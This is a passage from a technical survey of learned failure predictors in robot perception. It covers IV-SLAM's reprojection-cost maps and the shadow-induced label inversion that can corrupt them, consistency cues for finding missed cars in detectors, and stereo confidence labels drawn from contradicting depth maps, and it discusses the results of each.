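Most programs assume one fixed error distribution for the whole image, although a feature on low-contrast or repetitive texture is harder to locate than a sharp corner, and a feature on a pedestrian moves with the pedestrian. Programs like ORB-SLAM therefore discard matches that disagree strongly with the rest. Rabiee and Biswas pointed out in 2023 that this works best when most matches are right, but the worst failures happen when most are wrong. This method also keeps features that are slightly misplaced because of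 blur or shine. Other researchers used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by object type, to avoid taking features from people or cars. However, someone has to list the troublesome objects beforehand, and such networks usually have no category for shadows or reflections.

In IV-SLAM, the checker monitors the front end. It takes a single image and predicts how large the reprojection error would be for a feature at each pixel.

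### From scattered errors to a cost map

To make the labels, Rabiee and Biswas ran ORB-SLAM over recorded drives. After bundle adjustment had refined the pose and the map, their software calculated a cost for each matched feature, which is its squared reprojection error divided by the variance expected at the feature's scale. The division is needed because ORB-SLAM also searches shrunken copies of each image, where it locates features less precisely. A four-pixel error for a feature found in a half-size copy therefore counts the same as a two-pixel error for one found in the original. A high cost means that the feature is inconsistent with the pose and map that best fit all the features together.

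This gives costs at scattered points, but training the network requires a target for the whole image. The software fills the gaps by Gaussian process regression, which estimates the value at any point from known values nearby and also gives the uncertainty of the estimate. The software estimates the cost at the centre of each cell of a coarse grid, then enlarges the grid to image size to produce a cost map. The regression also smooths out differences between neighbouring features. Two features on the same wall can have very different errors, for example because the program has tracked one for longer.

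The estimated cost is unreliable far from any feature, so the software masks out pixels whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and training ignores the network's errors there. The mask would usually cover a clear sky or a blank wall, because neither has corners for the front end to find. The network's output for such areas is therefore untested, but this should do little harm, since the front end seldom takes features from them.

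The network combines MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier designed for phones, with layers that enlarge its output to the size of the image. It learns to reproduce the cost map from the image alone. Rabiee and Biswas's published code, *IV SLAM*, has a training mode that generates the labels as it processes a recording.

Since the network's input is a single image, it has no information about how fast the camera is turning. The forest drone's checker had a separate network for movement because sharp turns caused many of the failures in the component it checked. Rabiee and Biswas left using several frames for later work.

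These labels are specific to the component being checked. In perfectly still water, the reflection of a lamp post looks like an upside-down post below the ground and stays in place as the robot moves. The stereo algorithm in IVOA reports a hole there. For localisation, however, the reflected post is as good a landmark as a real one, so its features have small reprojection errors and are correctly labelled reliable. Ripples and highlights on shiny floors shift as the camera moves, which is probably why reflections were still among the causes of error that the IV-SLAM checker learned to recognise.

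### How a prediction weakens a feature

Before matching, IV-SLAM divides the image into cells and limits the number of features it takes from each. The limit is inversely proportional to the total predicted cost in the cell, so a cell with four times the cost of another is limited to a quarter as many features.

During bundle adjustment, it also reduces the influence of doubtful features. ORB-SLAM already uses a Huber loss, which squares small errors but lets large ones grow only in a straight line, so that one bad match can't drag the pose far. For a reprojection error e and a threshold θ, the loss is:

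- e² if e is at most θ
- 2θe − θ² if e is larger

IV-SLAM gives each feature its own threshold, which depends on the predicted cost c, a number between 0 and 1:

θ = θₘₐₓ × (1 − c) / (1 + c)

Suppose that θₘₐₓ is 2 and a feature has an error of 3 pixels:

| Predicted cost c | Threshold θ | Loss | Pull on the pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

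The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the feature pulls the pose towards itself. A feature with a cost of 0.9 has about a twentieth of the pull of one with a cost of 0. But if it already agrees with the pose to within 0.1 pixels, its pull is the same as any other feature's, so IV-SLAM reduces a doubtful feature's influence only where the feature disagrees with the rest.

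The formula in both papers gives the condition for the first case as x < θ, where x is the squared error, but the two cases meet only if the condition is x < θ². The 2020 paper sets θₘₐₓ to 7.82. With that threshold, the printed condition would make the loss drop from 7.82 to about −17 as x passed 7.82, so bundle adjustment could lower the total loss by making an error larger. Because 7.82 is the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution, a limit for squared errors, the maximum threshold for the unsquared error is probably its square root, about 2.8.

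### Fewer tracking failures, mostly on hard drives

Rabiee and Biswas compared IV-SLAM with ordinary ORB-SLAM on two datasets of their own and two public ones. For the real-world dataset, they drove a Jackal, the type of robot used in IVOA, more than 7 kilometres around a university campus over a week, indoors and outdoors. The simulated dataset covers more than 60 kilometres by car, on clear days, wet roads, and roads with snow or fallen leaves. They split both into training and test drives as for IVOA.

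When a program lost track of the camera, the researchers counted a failure and restarted the program from that point. They measured the error in the estimated movement over stretches of 2 metres on the robot and 20 metres in simulation.

| | IV-SLAM | ORB-SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: distance between tracking failures | 621 m | 357 m |
| Robot: translation error | 5.85% | 9.20% |
| Simulation: distance between tracking failures | 450 m | 313 m |
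| Simulation: translation error | 12.25% | 18.20% |
| KITTI (road driving): translation error | 0.77% | 0.77% |
| EuRoC (indoor drone flights): translation error | 4.74% | 5.64% |

On the robot, the distance between failures rose by 74%, but this figure is based on few failures. ORB-SLAM failed once every 357 metres, so the full 7 kilometres would contain about 20 failures for ORB-SLAM and 11 for IV-SLAM, and the test drives covered only part of that distance.

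The KITTI recordings contain few difficult scenes, and ORB-SLAM never lost track on them, so the checker had little to improve. On EuRoC, IV-SLAM's translation error was lower than ORB-SLAM's on six of the eleven sequences, higher on four and the same on one. About 70% of the average gain came from one sequence, V1_3, where the error fell from 14.86% to 7.85%. The tables give one value per sequence and don't report variation between runs, so the small differences on the other sequences may be due to chance.

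In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas noted that the error figures leave out any stretch where a program lost track of its position. ORB-SLAM failed more often, so its average leaves out more of the hard stretches and looks better than it should. The results for the robot and for the simulation as a whole are therefore stronger than the averages suggest.

In two of the simulated drives, numbers 7 and 32, IV-SLAM lost track but ORB-SLAM did not. Both include fast turns, during which the view changes so quickly that few features match from one frame to the next. IV-SLAM had taken fewer features from the rough asphalt near the car, as the checker's predictions required, and could not find others to replace them. ORB-SLAM kept the asphalt features and continued tracking, but with a large error. ORB-SLAM therefore has fewer failures on these drives, although a robot that detects it has lost track can stop,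 while one with a badly wrong position may keep driving.

Rabiee and Biswas did not test the two uses of the predictions separately. The failures on fast turns come from limiting the number of features. Reducing the features' influence in bundle adjustment would not have caused these failures, because it keeps every feature in the calculation.

They also tested the checker on its own in simulation, where the true camera pose and the distance to every surface are available. This let them measure errors against the truth, unlike in the tests of the drone and IVOA checkers. They ranked the features by predicted cost, much as Daftry and colleagues had ranked images. The curve of average reprojection error was well below that of a random order, but above that of a perfect ranking.

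### When most of the features are wrong

A reprojection error is a good label only if the estimated pose is right, and the robot's own shadow can make the pose estimate wrong. When the sun is behind the robot, its shadow falls on the pavement ahead. As the robot drives forward, the pavement's texture moves down the image, say by 8 pixels between two frames, while the shadow's outline stays at the same place in the image.

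Suppose 70 of 100 features are on the shadow and 30 on the pavement, and the back end estimates only one number, the distance that fixed objects have moved in the picture. The true distance is 8 pixels. The pavement features pull the estimate towards 8 and the shadow features pull it towards 0. With a threshold of 2 for every feature, the pulls balance at 0.86 pixels (70 × 0.86 = 30 × 2), as if the robot had barely moved. The shadow features then have an error of 0.86 pixels and the pavement features one of 7.14, so the labels would wrongly mark the shadow as reliable and the pavement as unreliable, an error called label inversion.

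If instead 30 features are on the shadow and 70 on the pavement, the estimate is 7.14 pixels and the labels are correct. A checker that has learned from such frames can also correct the estimate in the first frame. If it predicts a cost of 0.9 for the shadow and 0 for the pavement, the 70 shadow features have so little influence that the estimate moves to 7.75 pixels.

According to Rabiee and Biswas, the checker does not need many examples of complete failure because it can learn from errors that do not stop the tracking. For example, its training data often included large errors on the robot's shadow in scenes where enough other features kept the tracking accurate. The checker could then help in scenes where the shadow covered most of the features.

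Inverted labels would have the opposite effect. If the checker had learned to predict a cost of 0.9 for the pavement and 0 for the shadow, the estimate in the first frame would drop to 0.05 pixels, and the pavement features, the only correct ones, would have almost no influence. Collecting more data in similar light would not solve the problem, because it would produce more inverted labels.

### What the lidar check removes

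To keep such frames out of the training data, Rabiee and Biswas compared each estimated pose with one from an onboard lidar, which the robot's shadow does not affect. After the drives, they processed the recordings with LeGO-LOAM, a SLAM program for lidar, using extra rounds of optimisation for accuracy. The labelling software skipped any frame where the two poses differed too much.

The test for "too much" is a chi-square test at the 5% level. Put simply, it divides each difference between the poses by the error expected in the lidar pose, squares the results and adds them up. A pose has six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, which sets the limit at 12.6. If the expected error in position is 2 centimetres, a pose that is 6 centimetres off in one direction gives a total of 9 and passes, while one that is 8 centimetres off gives 16 and fails.

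The labels on the real robot therefore depended on the lidar, but only for what Rabiee and Biswas call loose supervision. They used the lidar only to select frames, so it could be less accurate than if they had calculated the errors directly from its poses. This is an advantage, but they did not report an experiment without the lidar check, which would show how often inversion happens in ordinary driving.

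Comparing whole poses also rejects some good frames. According to the 2020 paper, the software compares the robot's position in the world. Visual SLAM drifts as small errors add up over a drive, and after enough drift a frame would fail the test even if all its features were excellent, so the later parts of long drives would supply fewer labels. The 2023 paper instead describes comparing the movement between two frames, which would avoid this. In 2020, Rabiee and Biswas also set the expected error in the lidar pose to a fixed, deliberately low value, which makes the test stricter and discards more frames.

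More importantly, the labelling limits which kinds of failure the checker can learn. The check removes frames in which the pose was wrong. Frames in which ORB-SLAM lost track altogether also drop out, because they have no matched features to label. The checker therefore learns only from frames in which ORB-SLAM mostly worked, and it learns which parts of those frames are unreliable.

That is enough for a cause that covers a small part of the image in some frames and a large part in others, such as a shadow, a pedestrian or a patch of glare, but not for one that affects the whole image whenever it appears. Severe motion blur and near darkness spoil nearly all the features at once, so the frames where they matter most are missing from the training data. The EuRoC results include one tracking failure, caused by severe motion blur, which happened both with and without the checker.

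Even a correct prediction would not have improved the pose estimate much there. If every feature is predicted to be equally unreliable, each one has less influence on the estimate, but their relative influence hardly changes. The robot could still use the prediction as a signal to slow down, which IV-SLAM did not do but Rabiee and Biswas suggested as future work.

### Later systems that learn which features to rely on

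More recent work still aims to weight features by reliability but gets its labels from a different source. *Statistical Uncertainty Learning for Robust Visual-Inertial State Estimation* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the system's own results, with no outside reference. The system has cameras and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. After each bundle adjustment, it calculates where each image would place a map point. If these positions are widely spread, it gives the point less weight in the next adjustment. On EuRoC, this reduced translation error by about 24% and rotation error by about 42% on average, compared with fixed weights.

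This system has no checker in the sense used here, because it predicts nothing from the look of the image and can judge a point only after seeing it several times. Its weighting can also become inverted. Choi and colleagues expect poor starting weights to correct themselves as evidence accumulates, but if most of the points are on a moving shadow, those points will be consistent with one another and gain weight with each round. The inertial sensor gives some protection because it detects the robot's motion.

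Reprojection errors can also provide labels for retraining the component itself, instead of training a separate checker. *Good Deep Features to Track* (Gottam, Zhang and Keras, 2025) used these errors to retrain SuperPoint, a neural network that finds features. The retrained network took fewer features from water and terrain and more from rigid structures. On daytime recordings from a boat in a narrow canal, it tracked the boat's path better than both the original network and ORB features. The authors call these results preliminary, and they did not retrain the network that matches the features. As they describe it, the errors come from the system's own estimate of the boat's movement, with no lidar check, so an image filled mostly with moving water could invert the labels.

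Two systems from 2026 address this weakness. *DROID-SLAM in the Wild* (2026) is designed for scenes with many moving objects. It measures reliability by comparing the appearance of matching places in two images, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. This replaces reprojection errors, which can become unreliable when large parts of the scene move. If a person appears where a wall should be, the features differ and the system assigns a high uncertainty. These features describe what something is more than its exact position, so a slightly wrong pose should matter less than it does for reprojection errors. For the same reason, they may not detect a moving shadow, since pavement may have similar features in shade and in sunlight.

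*SCOUT-SLAM* (2026) addresses a similar loop in systems that build a detailed three-dimensional model of the scene while they track the camera. If such a system estimates reliability from the model, a poor pose makes a poor model, which then gives wrong weights for the next pose. SCOUT-SLAM breaks the loop by learning the tracking weights separately from the model, based on how well image features agree between views. It also guards against assigning too much uncertainty to static parts of the scene, the same error that a system would learn from inverted labels.

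*FLoTS-SLAM* (2026) keeps all pixels in the calculation but gives uncertain ones little weight. The same rule might have kept IV-SLAM from losing track on the two fast drives, where it removed features it could not replace.

*MomentBA* (2026) estimates uncertainty from image-matching scores, without a network to predict it. When a program searches for a feature in the next image, it scores how well each nearby position matches. If the high scores form a narrow peak, the match is precise. If they stretch along a line, as they do on the edge of a door, the position is uncertain in that direction only. *MomentBA* converts the shape of the peak into a weight for each direction, whereas IV-SLAM gives each feature a single threshold. *MomentBA* improved accuracy on EuRoC and on a difficult simulated dataset. But because it measures only how clear a match is, it would rate the sharp corner of a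 moving shadow as precise, while a checker trained on reprojection errors can learn that shadows are a bad choice.

Cioffi and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?*, tested how much learned weights contribute on their own. They took ORB-SLAM3, a later version of the program, and replaced its matching method with a neural network trained on simulated scenes. The network also gives a confidence for each match, which they used as a weight in bundle adjustment in one version and ignored in another. They then ran the versions on ten recordings from a racing drone, one of the hardest tests for visual SLAM:

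| Version | Recordings completed |
|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 4 of 10 |
| with learned matching | 5 of 10 |
| with learned matching and learned weights | 10 of 10 |

The weighted version also rejects low-confidence matches when adding new points to the map, so not all of the gain comes from the weighting. In two recordings, missing camera frames made every version of ORB-SLAM3 lose track near the end, and the comparison covers only the part before the gap.

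On the drone recordings that both learned versions completed, the weights reduced the position error in two and increased it in three. IV-SLAM showed the same pattern on KITTI and EuRoC, with little effect on easy recordings and a large effect on a few hard ones. Cioffi and Scaramuzza got their weights from a network that takes both images of a pair as input. The network learned from simulated scenes with known answers, so its training data did not have to leave out the frames in which tracking failed. However, unlike IV-SLAM's checker, it does not learn from the places where the robot works.

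## Missed road users found by tracking breaks and stereo disagreement

In IV-SLAM, a bad measurement conflicts with the pose and map that the other measurements support. The object detector in a self-driving car is a neural network that takes one image and draws a box around each car or pedestrian, with a confidence score. If it misses a car, it produces no box, so unlike in IV-SLAM, there is no bad measurement to compare with anything.

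In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) searched for missed cars by comparing a detector's results on pairs of similar images. A detector often finds a car in one frame but misses it in the next, or finds it in only one of two stereo images, even though the images hardly differ. The researchers did not look for false detections, because a test driver notices when the vehicle brakes or swerves for nothing, and because good detectors miss many more cars than they falsely report.

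### How the two cues propose a missed car

The temporal cue uses a tracker, a program that follows an image patch from frame to frame, to estimate where the cars that the detector found earlier are now. The software pairs these tracked boxes with the detector's boxes in the current frame. Two boxes can pair only if their shared area is at least half of the total area they cover. A tracked box without a partner becomes a proposal, a place where the detector may have missed a car.

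The stereo cue uses a disparity map, which gives the sideways shift of each pixel between the left and right images. Suppose the detector finds a car between columns 300 and 380 of the right image, and the median shift inside that box is 20 pixels. The car should then be between columns 320 and 400 of the left image. If the detector has no matching box there, the shifted box is proposed as a miss. Errors in the shift can cause false proposals for small cars. If a box is 20 pixels wide and the shift is wrong by 10, the shifted box and the detector's box share only a third of their combined area, so the software proposes a miss even though the detector found the car in both images.

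Both cues compare the detector's output on one image with its output on another, so they can reveal a missed car only if the detector finds it at least once. In IVOA, the Kinect could detect obstacles that the stereo algorithm never found.

In an invented example, a car pulls out of a driveway and stays in view of both cameras for six frames. The table lists the resulting proposals for the left image, assuming the tracker does not lose the car once it has a detection to follow.

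| Frame | Left image | Right image | Temporal cue | Stereo cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | missed | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | missed | found | nothing | proposal |
| 3 | found | found | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | missed | found | proposal | proposal |
| 5 | missed | missed | proposal | nothing |
| 6 | found | found | nothing | nothing |

The detector misses the car in four left images, and the cues propose three of these. Neither cue proposes frame 1, because the tracker has no earlier detection to carry forward and the detector missed the car in the right image too. Ramanagopal and colleagues use a car leaving a driveway as an example of why a late detection may not prevent a collision. Yet their tracker only runs forward, so it cannot propose any frame before the first detection. On a recorded drive, software could also run the tracker backwards from frame 3 and propose frames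 1 and 2.

Suppose a second car is parked at the kerb and the detector misses it in both images of all six frames. These twelve misses produce no proposals, a limit that Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge.

### Where the classifier's labels come from

Many proposals are wrong. The tracker may drift off a car or follow the same one twice, a lorry may hide the car in one of the images, or the original detection may have been false. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a random forest for each cue to accept or reject its proposals. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

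The random forest never sees the image. For each proposal it receives eleven numbers:

- the position of the box, its width and height, and its confidence (five numbers)
- how many of the detector's boxes overlap it, with their median overlap and median confidence (three numbers)
- the same three figures for other tracked or shifted boxes

The temporal version also receives the track length, which mattered little. The overlap with other tracked or shifted boxes and the proposal's position and size mattered more.

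Ramanagopal and colleagues took their training labels from simulated ground truth rather than from consistency checks. They generated driving sequences with a video game engine, which provides the true position of every car, and counted a proposal as a real miss if it matched a car that the detector had not found. The disagreement between images only selected the candidates. The researchers also trained the detectors and the tracker on annotated data. The paper calls the method automatic in the sense that it needs no annotation of the new recordings it searches.

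While driving, this checker needs the detector's boxes and either a tracker or a second camera, so it can't work from raw input alone. Most self-driving cars already have these, and the classifier took 5 milliseconds per frame, so it could run on the road. But it can only react to a disagreement that has already occurred, whereas IVOA's checker can warn about a patch of floor before anything contradicts the stereo algorithm.

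### How many proposals were right

The simulated dataset has 104 sequences with 80,655 stereo pairs. Ramanagopal and colleagues used 12 sequences to train the tracker and the classifiers, and the other 92 for testing. They then applied the whole system, without retraining, to real recordings from KITTI. They repeated the experiment with three detectors, SSD, Faster R-CNN and RRC, of which RRC was the most accurate.

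As a baseline, they accepted every proposal. This is what a system would do if it treated each disagreement as a consistency label. They scored both versions by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that ranked every real miss above every wrong proposal would score 1. For the baseline, the score should simply be the share of proposals that were real misses. On KITTI the scores were:

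| Detector | Temporal, every proposal | Temporal, with classifier | Stereo, every proposal | Stereo, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Disagreement alone was a fairly good label with the best detector, but with the other two, up to nearly half of the proposals were wrong. The baseline did worse on the simulated test sequences, scoring between 0.44 and 0.81, possibly because those sequences contain many small and partly hidden cars.

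The two cues mostly found different errors. With RRC on KITTI, the temporal cue predicted 1,335 misses and the stereo cue predicted 1,509, but only 493 were predicted by both.

These scores cover only the proposals, so a classifier with 100% recall could still leave out misses that the cues never proposed, such as the parked car from the example. The paper doesn't report the share of all misses that the system finds, but its F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) allow a rough estimate. Adding the accepted proposals to RRC's detections raised F1 from 83.95% to 87.52%. If there were no phantoms before or after, the share of cars found rose from 72% to 78%, so the system recovered about a fifth of the missed cars. It would have recovered more if some of the added boxes were phantoms. F1 rose by 4.22 points for SSD and only 0.87 for Faster R-CNN.

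Ramanagopal and colleagues also mapped the predicted misses along a route through Oxford and found several junctions that had about twice as many per frame as similar junctions. A company could use such a map to decide where to test more. But a junction where the detector always misses the same parked cars would look safe on the map.

### Turning the breaks into training data

Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, used breaks in detection without ground-truth annotations to sort them. They retrained the detector on its own errors rather than training a checker.

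Researchers ran face and pedestrian detectors on videos from YouTube and television. For each confident detection, their software searched for the same image patch in the five frames before and after. If the detector had no matching box in those frames, the software labelled the detection false. If a single frame had no detection but the frames on either side did, the software labelled it a missed object.

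Checking both earlier and later frames can change which error is flagged. If a detector reports a car only in frame 3, Jin and colleagues' rule labels that detection a phantom, while Ramanagopal and colleagues' tracker would carry the box forward and propose a miss in frame 4. Jin and colleagues' rule is also narrower, because it would skip the two-frame gap in the driveway example.

Jin and colleagues checked samples of the labels by hand. Of 511 face detections labeled as phantoms, 453 were phantoms, 16 were real faces, and the rest were ambiguous. Of 328 pedestrian detections labeled as phantoms, 244 were phantoms. The labels for missed objects were more accurate, with 94% correct for faces and 83% for pedestrians.

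Retraining on the phantoms reduced the average miss rate of a Faster R-CNN pedestrian detector from 23.8% to 18.8%. Retraining on the missed pedestrians reduced it to 19.4%, and using both reduced it to 18.7%. Training for longer on the old data gave 22.4%, so most of the gain came from the mined examples. For faces the gain was small, and a different detector, RetinaNet, got slightly worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that RetinaNet's training method puts extra weight on difficult examples, which include the wrongly labelled ones.

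Jin and colleagues' labelling works only for errors that come and go. They claim only that isolated detections are usually phantoms, which leaves open the possibility that many phantoms last for several frames. The software accepts any detection that lasts that long as a real object, so a lasting phantom becomes a training example of a face. A face that the detector never finds has no box, so training treats that part of the picture as background. Ramanagopal and colleagues expected the same difficulty with missed cars and left retraining to later work.

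In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote similar rules as short programs that check a detector's output. One raises an alert when a vehicle disappears from a video and soon returns, and another when a camera detector has no box where a lidar detector has one. They inspected 50 alerts from each rule by hand and found that 96% of the first set and 98% of the second were real errors. Some of the errors had a higher confidence than 94% of all boxes, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence boxes would have missed them.

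The software can also fill the gap, for example with the average of the boxes in nearby frames. Kang and colleagues retrained a detector on 1,000 frames from a street camera at night, 750 of them with such gaps, and its average precision rose from 34.4% to 49.9%. The detector had originally been trained on still photographs, so part of this gain may come from adapting to the camera. Kang and colleagues do not report a control like Jin and colleagues' longer training. For a self-driving dataset, they used boxes from the lidar detector instead, because the dataset has only two frames per second, too few to check for flickering.

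### Objects that the detector never finds

How many road users these methods leave out depends on how often a detector misses the same object in every frame. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) measured this for a person detector on a standard tracking benchmark. It counted a person as covered if at least one detection, in any frame, overlapped the true box by more than half. With a permissive threshold, 18% of people were never covered. Removing only the 10% of detections with the lowest confidence raised this to 55%.

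No tracker could have proposed those people from that camera alone. The figures also understate the problem, because a person counts as covered after a single detection, even one in the last frame. Detectors have improved since 2017, so current shares may be lower, but the threshold still matters to anyone who makes labels this way, because a permissive one gives the tracker both more people to follow and more false detections.

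Some standard statistics give similar information. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends counting "mostly lost" objects, which a system tracks for less than 20% of the time they are in view, to show how many objects it consistently misses.

Motro and Ghosh (2019) point out in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that consecutive frames are very similar, so a detector that misses an object in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. Most trackers nevertheless assume that misses are independent. In one KITTI recording, a detector that used lidar missed a distant car for three frames, probably because the car was black and reflected little laser light. If a tracker assumes independent misses with a probability of 5%, three in a row reduce its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. The estimate falls only to 87.5%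 if the tracker assumes that misses tend to persist.

The choice affects labelling because once a tracker drops a car, it also stops flagging when the detector misses it. But allowing for persistent misses raised Motro and Ghosh's overall tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one.

Even a tracker that tolerates many missed detections eventually drops the object. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle's tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If this tracker also supplied the proposals, they would stop just as the misses became most dangerous.

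### Predicting missed objects without a second view

Human annotators can mark a parked car that the detector never finds. Several groups have trained predictors of missed objects on such annotations, and these predictors need no tracker or second camera at run time.

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, used the internal activity of a traffic sign detector to find signs it had missed. When the detector misses a sign, its intermediate layers often still respond at that place, but too weakly to produce a detection. They trained a classifier to tell these responses from responses to other things. On Belgian road images, the classifier found 80% of the missed signs among its candidates, and 90% of its alarms were right. At the same recall, a classifier that looked at image patches, much like IVOA's, had a precision of only 49%. In simulated fog, the two precisions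 were 77% and 26%.

The comparison is not quite even, because the patch classifier had to classify every box that the detector had rejected, while Rahman and colleagues' classifier was applied only to places with a strong response, which left out signs that caused no such response.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, built a predictor that finds missed cars from the image alone. They ran SSD on KITTI, collected 13,265 annotated cars it missed, and trained a second network to draw boxes around only the missed cars. On test images, this network found 88% of the cars SSD missed, with a precision of 82%. The recall covers all the annotated cars that SSD missed, so it is a harder test than scoring only the proposals.

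More than 28% of the missed cars were not especially small, distant, hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture. Yang and colleagues conclude that hand-picked features cannot describe missed cars, so a network has to learn what they look like.

The predictor takes an image and draws boxes around cars, so it is in effect a second car detector. SSD was trained on general photographs, while the predictor was trained on KITTI, so the predictor may have found many cars simply because its training images were more like the test scenes. Yang and colleagues do not report retraining SSD on the same annotations, which would have shown whether a separate predictor was worthwhile.

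They could also have trained the network on the proposals from tracking breaks, which would have made it a checker with consistency labels. None of these systems is one. A car that the detector loses for two frames can look much like one it never finds, so such a checker might learn to warn about both. But cars without a proposal would be treated as background in its training images, which would teach it not to warn about them.

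The most recent of these predictors also relies on annotations. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) feed activity from four stages of a detector's network into a small model that predicts whether the detector has missed anything in the frame. They train this model on images the detector was not trained on. It gives one answer per frame, so a missed car far down the road counts as much as a missed pedestrian in front of the bumper, and the answer does not show where the missed object is.

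The model is evaluated by AUROC, the chance that it gives a frame with a miss a higher score than a frame without one. Guessing would get 0.5. On KITTI the model reached 0.91 with one detector and 0.84 with another. On BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset, it reached 0.80 and 0.72. In all four cases it did better than models that used only the last stage or the detector's confidence.

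The results at the chosen threshold are more mixed. In the case with an AUROC of 0.72, the model flagged all but 3% of the frames with a miss, but its F1 score of 0.81 implies a precision of about 69%, so nearly a third of its warnings were false alarms. In the case with an AUROC of 0.91, it failed to flag 21% of the frames with a miss, compared with 6% for a simpler model.

Some of the false alarms may come from annotation errors. Keser and Knoll show a KITTI frame in which the detector correctly found distant vehicles that nobody had annotated. Motro and Ghosh also found an unannotated vehicle in KITTI, which made a correct detection look false. Ramanagopal and colleagues scored their proposals against KITTI's annotations, so a correct proposal for an unannotated car would have counted as a mistake.

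## Stereo matching that learns from depth maps that contradict each other

A stereo matcher gives a depth for almost every pixel, whereas a detector that misses a car leaves nothing to compare. If the matcher processes images of the same street from several places, its depth maps overlap, and where two of them contradict each other, at least one is wrong. In *Using Self-Contradiction to Learn Confidence Measures in Stereo Vision*, Mostegel, Rumpler and colleagues (2016) turned these contradictions into labels. Because the labels come from the matcher's own output, the method needs no Kinect or laser scanner, but it does need a static scene and a known camera position for every image.

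The labels train a confidence model, which estimates how likely each depth is to be right. Unlike the checkers described so far, it also uses the matcher's output, such as how much better the best match scores than the next best.

### How other views confirm or contradict a depth

Two depth maps made from nearly the same place tend to contain the same mistakes, so their agreement means little. The labelling software therefore first counts how much support each depth has. Another map supports a point if it meets two conditions:

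- The directions from the point to the two camera pairs differ by more than 10 degrees.
- The two depths agree within two standard deviations. The standard deviation comes from the camera geometry and grows with distance.

The software sorts the supporting views into 10-degree bins and counts the bins that contain at least one view. Views 14 and 17 degrees away fall in the same bin, so they count once, and a view 25 degrees away adds a second bin.

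Next comes a vote on each pixel. A measurement from another map counts only if it has support from at least one bin and is more precise than the pixel's own depth. If it lies within two standard deviations of the pixel's depth, the software adds a positive vote. If it lies outside, the software adds a negative vote, but only where the lines of sight conflict:

- **Free-space violation:** the other measurement sits in front of the pixel's point on the pixel's own line of sight, so the camera could not have seen the point.
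- **Occlusion:** the pixel's point sits in front of the other measurement on the other camera's line of sight, so that camera could not have seen what it measured.

Ordinary occlusion produces neither conflict. If a lamp post stands between the other camera and the point, the other map records the depth of the post and has no information about what is behind it, so there is no vote.

Each vote's strength is the measurement's support divided by its standard deviation. The sign of the total gives the label, and a pixel without votes stays unlabelled at this stage.

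In an invented example that considers only distances along a pixel's line of sight, the matcher places the surface at 20 metres with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, so the tolerance is 1.2 metres.

| Other map | Distance | Standard deviation | Support | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.5 m | 0.20 m | 2 | +10 |
| B | 17.0 m | 0.25 m | 1 | −4 |
| C | 20.1 m | 0.80 m | 3 | none (less precise than the pixel) |
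| D | 14.0 m | 0.30 m | 0 | none (no support) |

The total is +6, so the pixel becomes a positive example. Suppose the matcher had wrongly placed the surface at 25 metres. The standard deviation grows with the square of the distance, to 0.94 metres, which makes C precise enough to vote. A, B and C all lie in front of the point by more than the tolerance, so the total is −17.75 and the pixel becomes a negative example.

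Some areas contain so many errors that no measurement there has support. For these, the software collects the depths that other maps project into the pixel and takes the nearest one that at least three votes back. If the matcher's depth is clearly nearer still, the label is negative. This step drops the support rule and finds only surfaces that float in front of the real one. (The printed tolerance for this step uses the reciprocal of the standard deviation, which would make it stricter for less certain points. Mostegel and colleagues probably meant the standard deviation itself.)

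### Label accuracy against laser data

On KITTI, where a laser scanner provides the reference, the labels were checked at points that had both a label and a laser reading. They were right for 97.3% of these points with semi-global matching (SGM), a widely used stereo method that penalises jumps in depth between neighbouring pixels, and for 95.3% with SPS, a method that fits small slanted planes to the image. With either method, the labels covered slightly less than half of the laser points. On photographs of a fountain, the labels were 95.1% accurate and covered 30% of the reference.

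The 10-degree rule causes the gaps in coverage. When a car with a camera 1.6 metres above the road drives 10 metres straight ahead, the direction to a house front that was 20 metres ahead and 8 metres to the side changes by 17 degrees. But the direction to a spot on the road that was 20 metres straight ahead changes by less than 5 degrees. The middle of the road, where a car most needs reliable depth, therefore gets few positive labels.

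Mostegel and colleagues then trained three existing confidence models, all random forests with different input features. They trained one version of each on laser data for eight KITTI images, the usual choice in this field, and another on automatic labels for 195 short sequences, which provided about ten times as many examples. They scored each model with a curve like that of Daftry and colleagues, but used the error rate of pixels instead of the depth error of images. The table gives the area under this curve divided by the area for a perfect ranking, so 1 would be ideal.

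| Matcher | Confidence model | Trained on laser data | Trained on automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | Ensemble | 1.97 | 1.95 |
| SGM | Park | 1.93 | 1.92 |
| SGM | GCP | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| SPS | Ensemble | 5.86 | 5.43 |
| SPS | Park | 6.23 | 5.61 |
| SPS | GCP | 8.28 | 7.95 |

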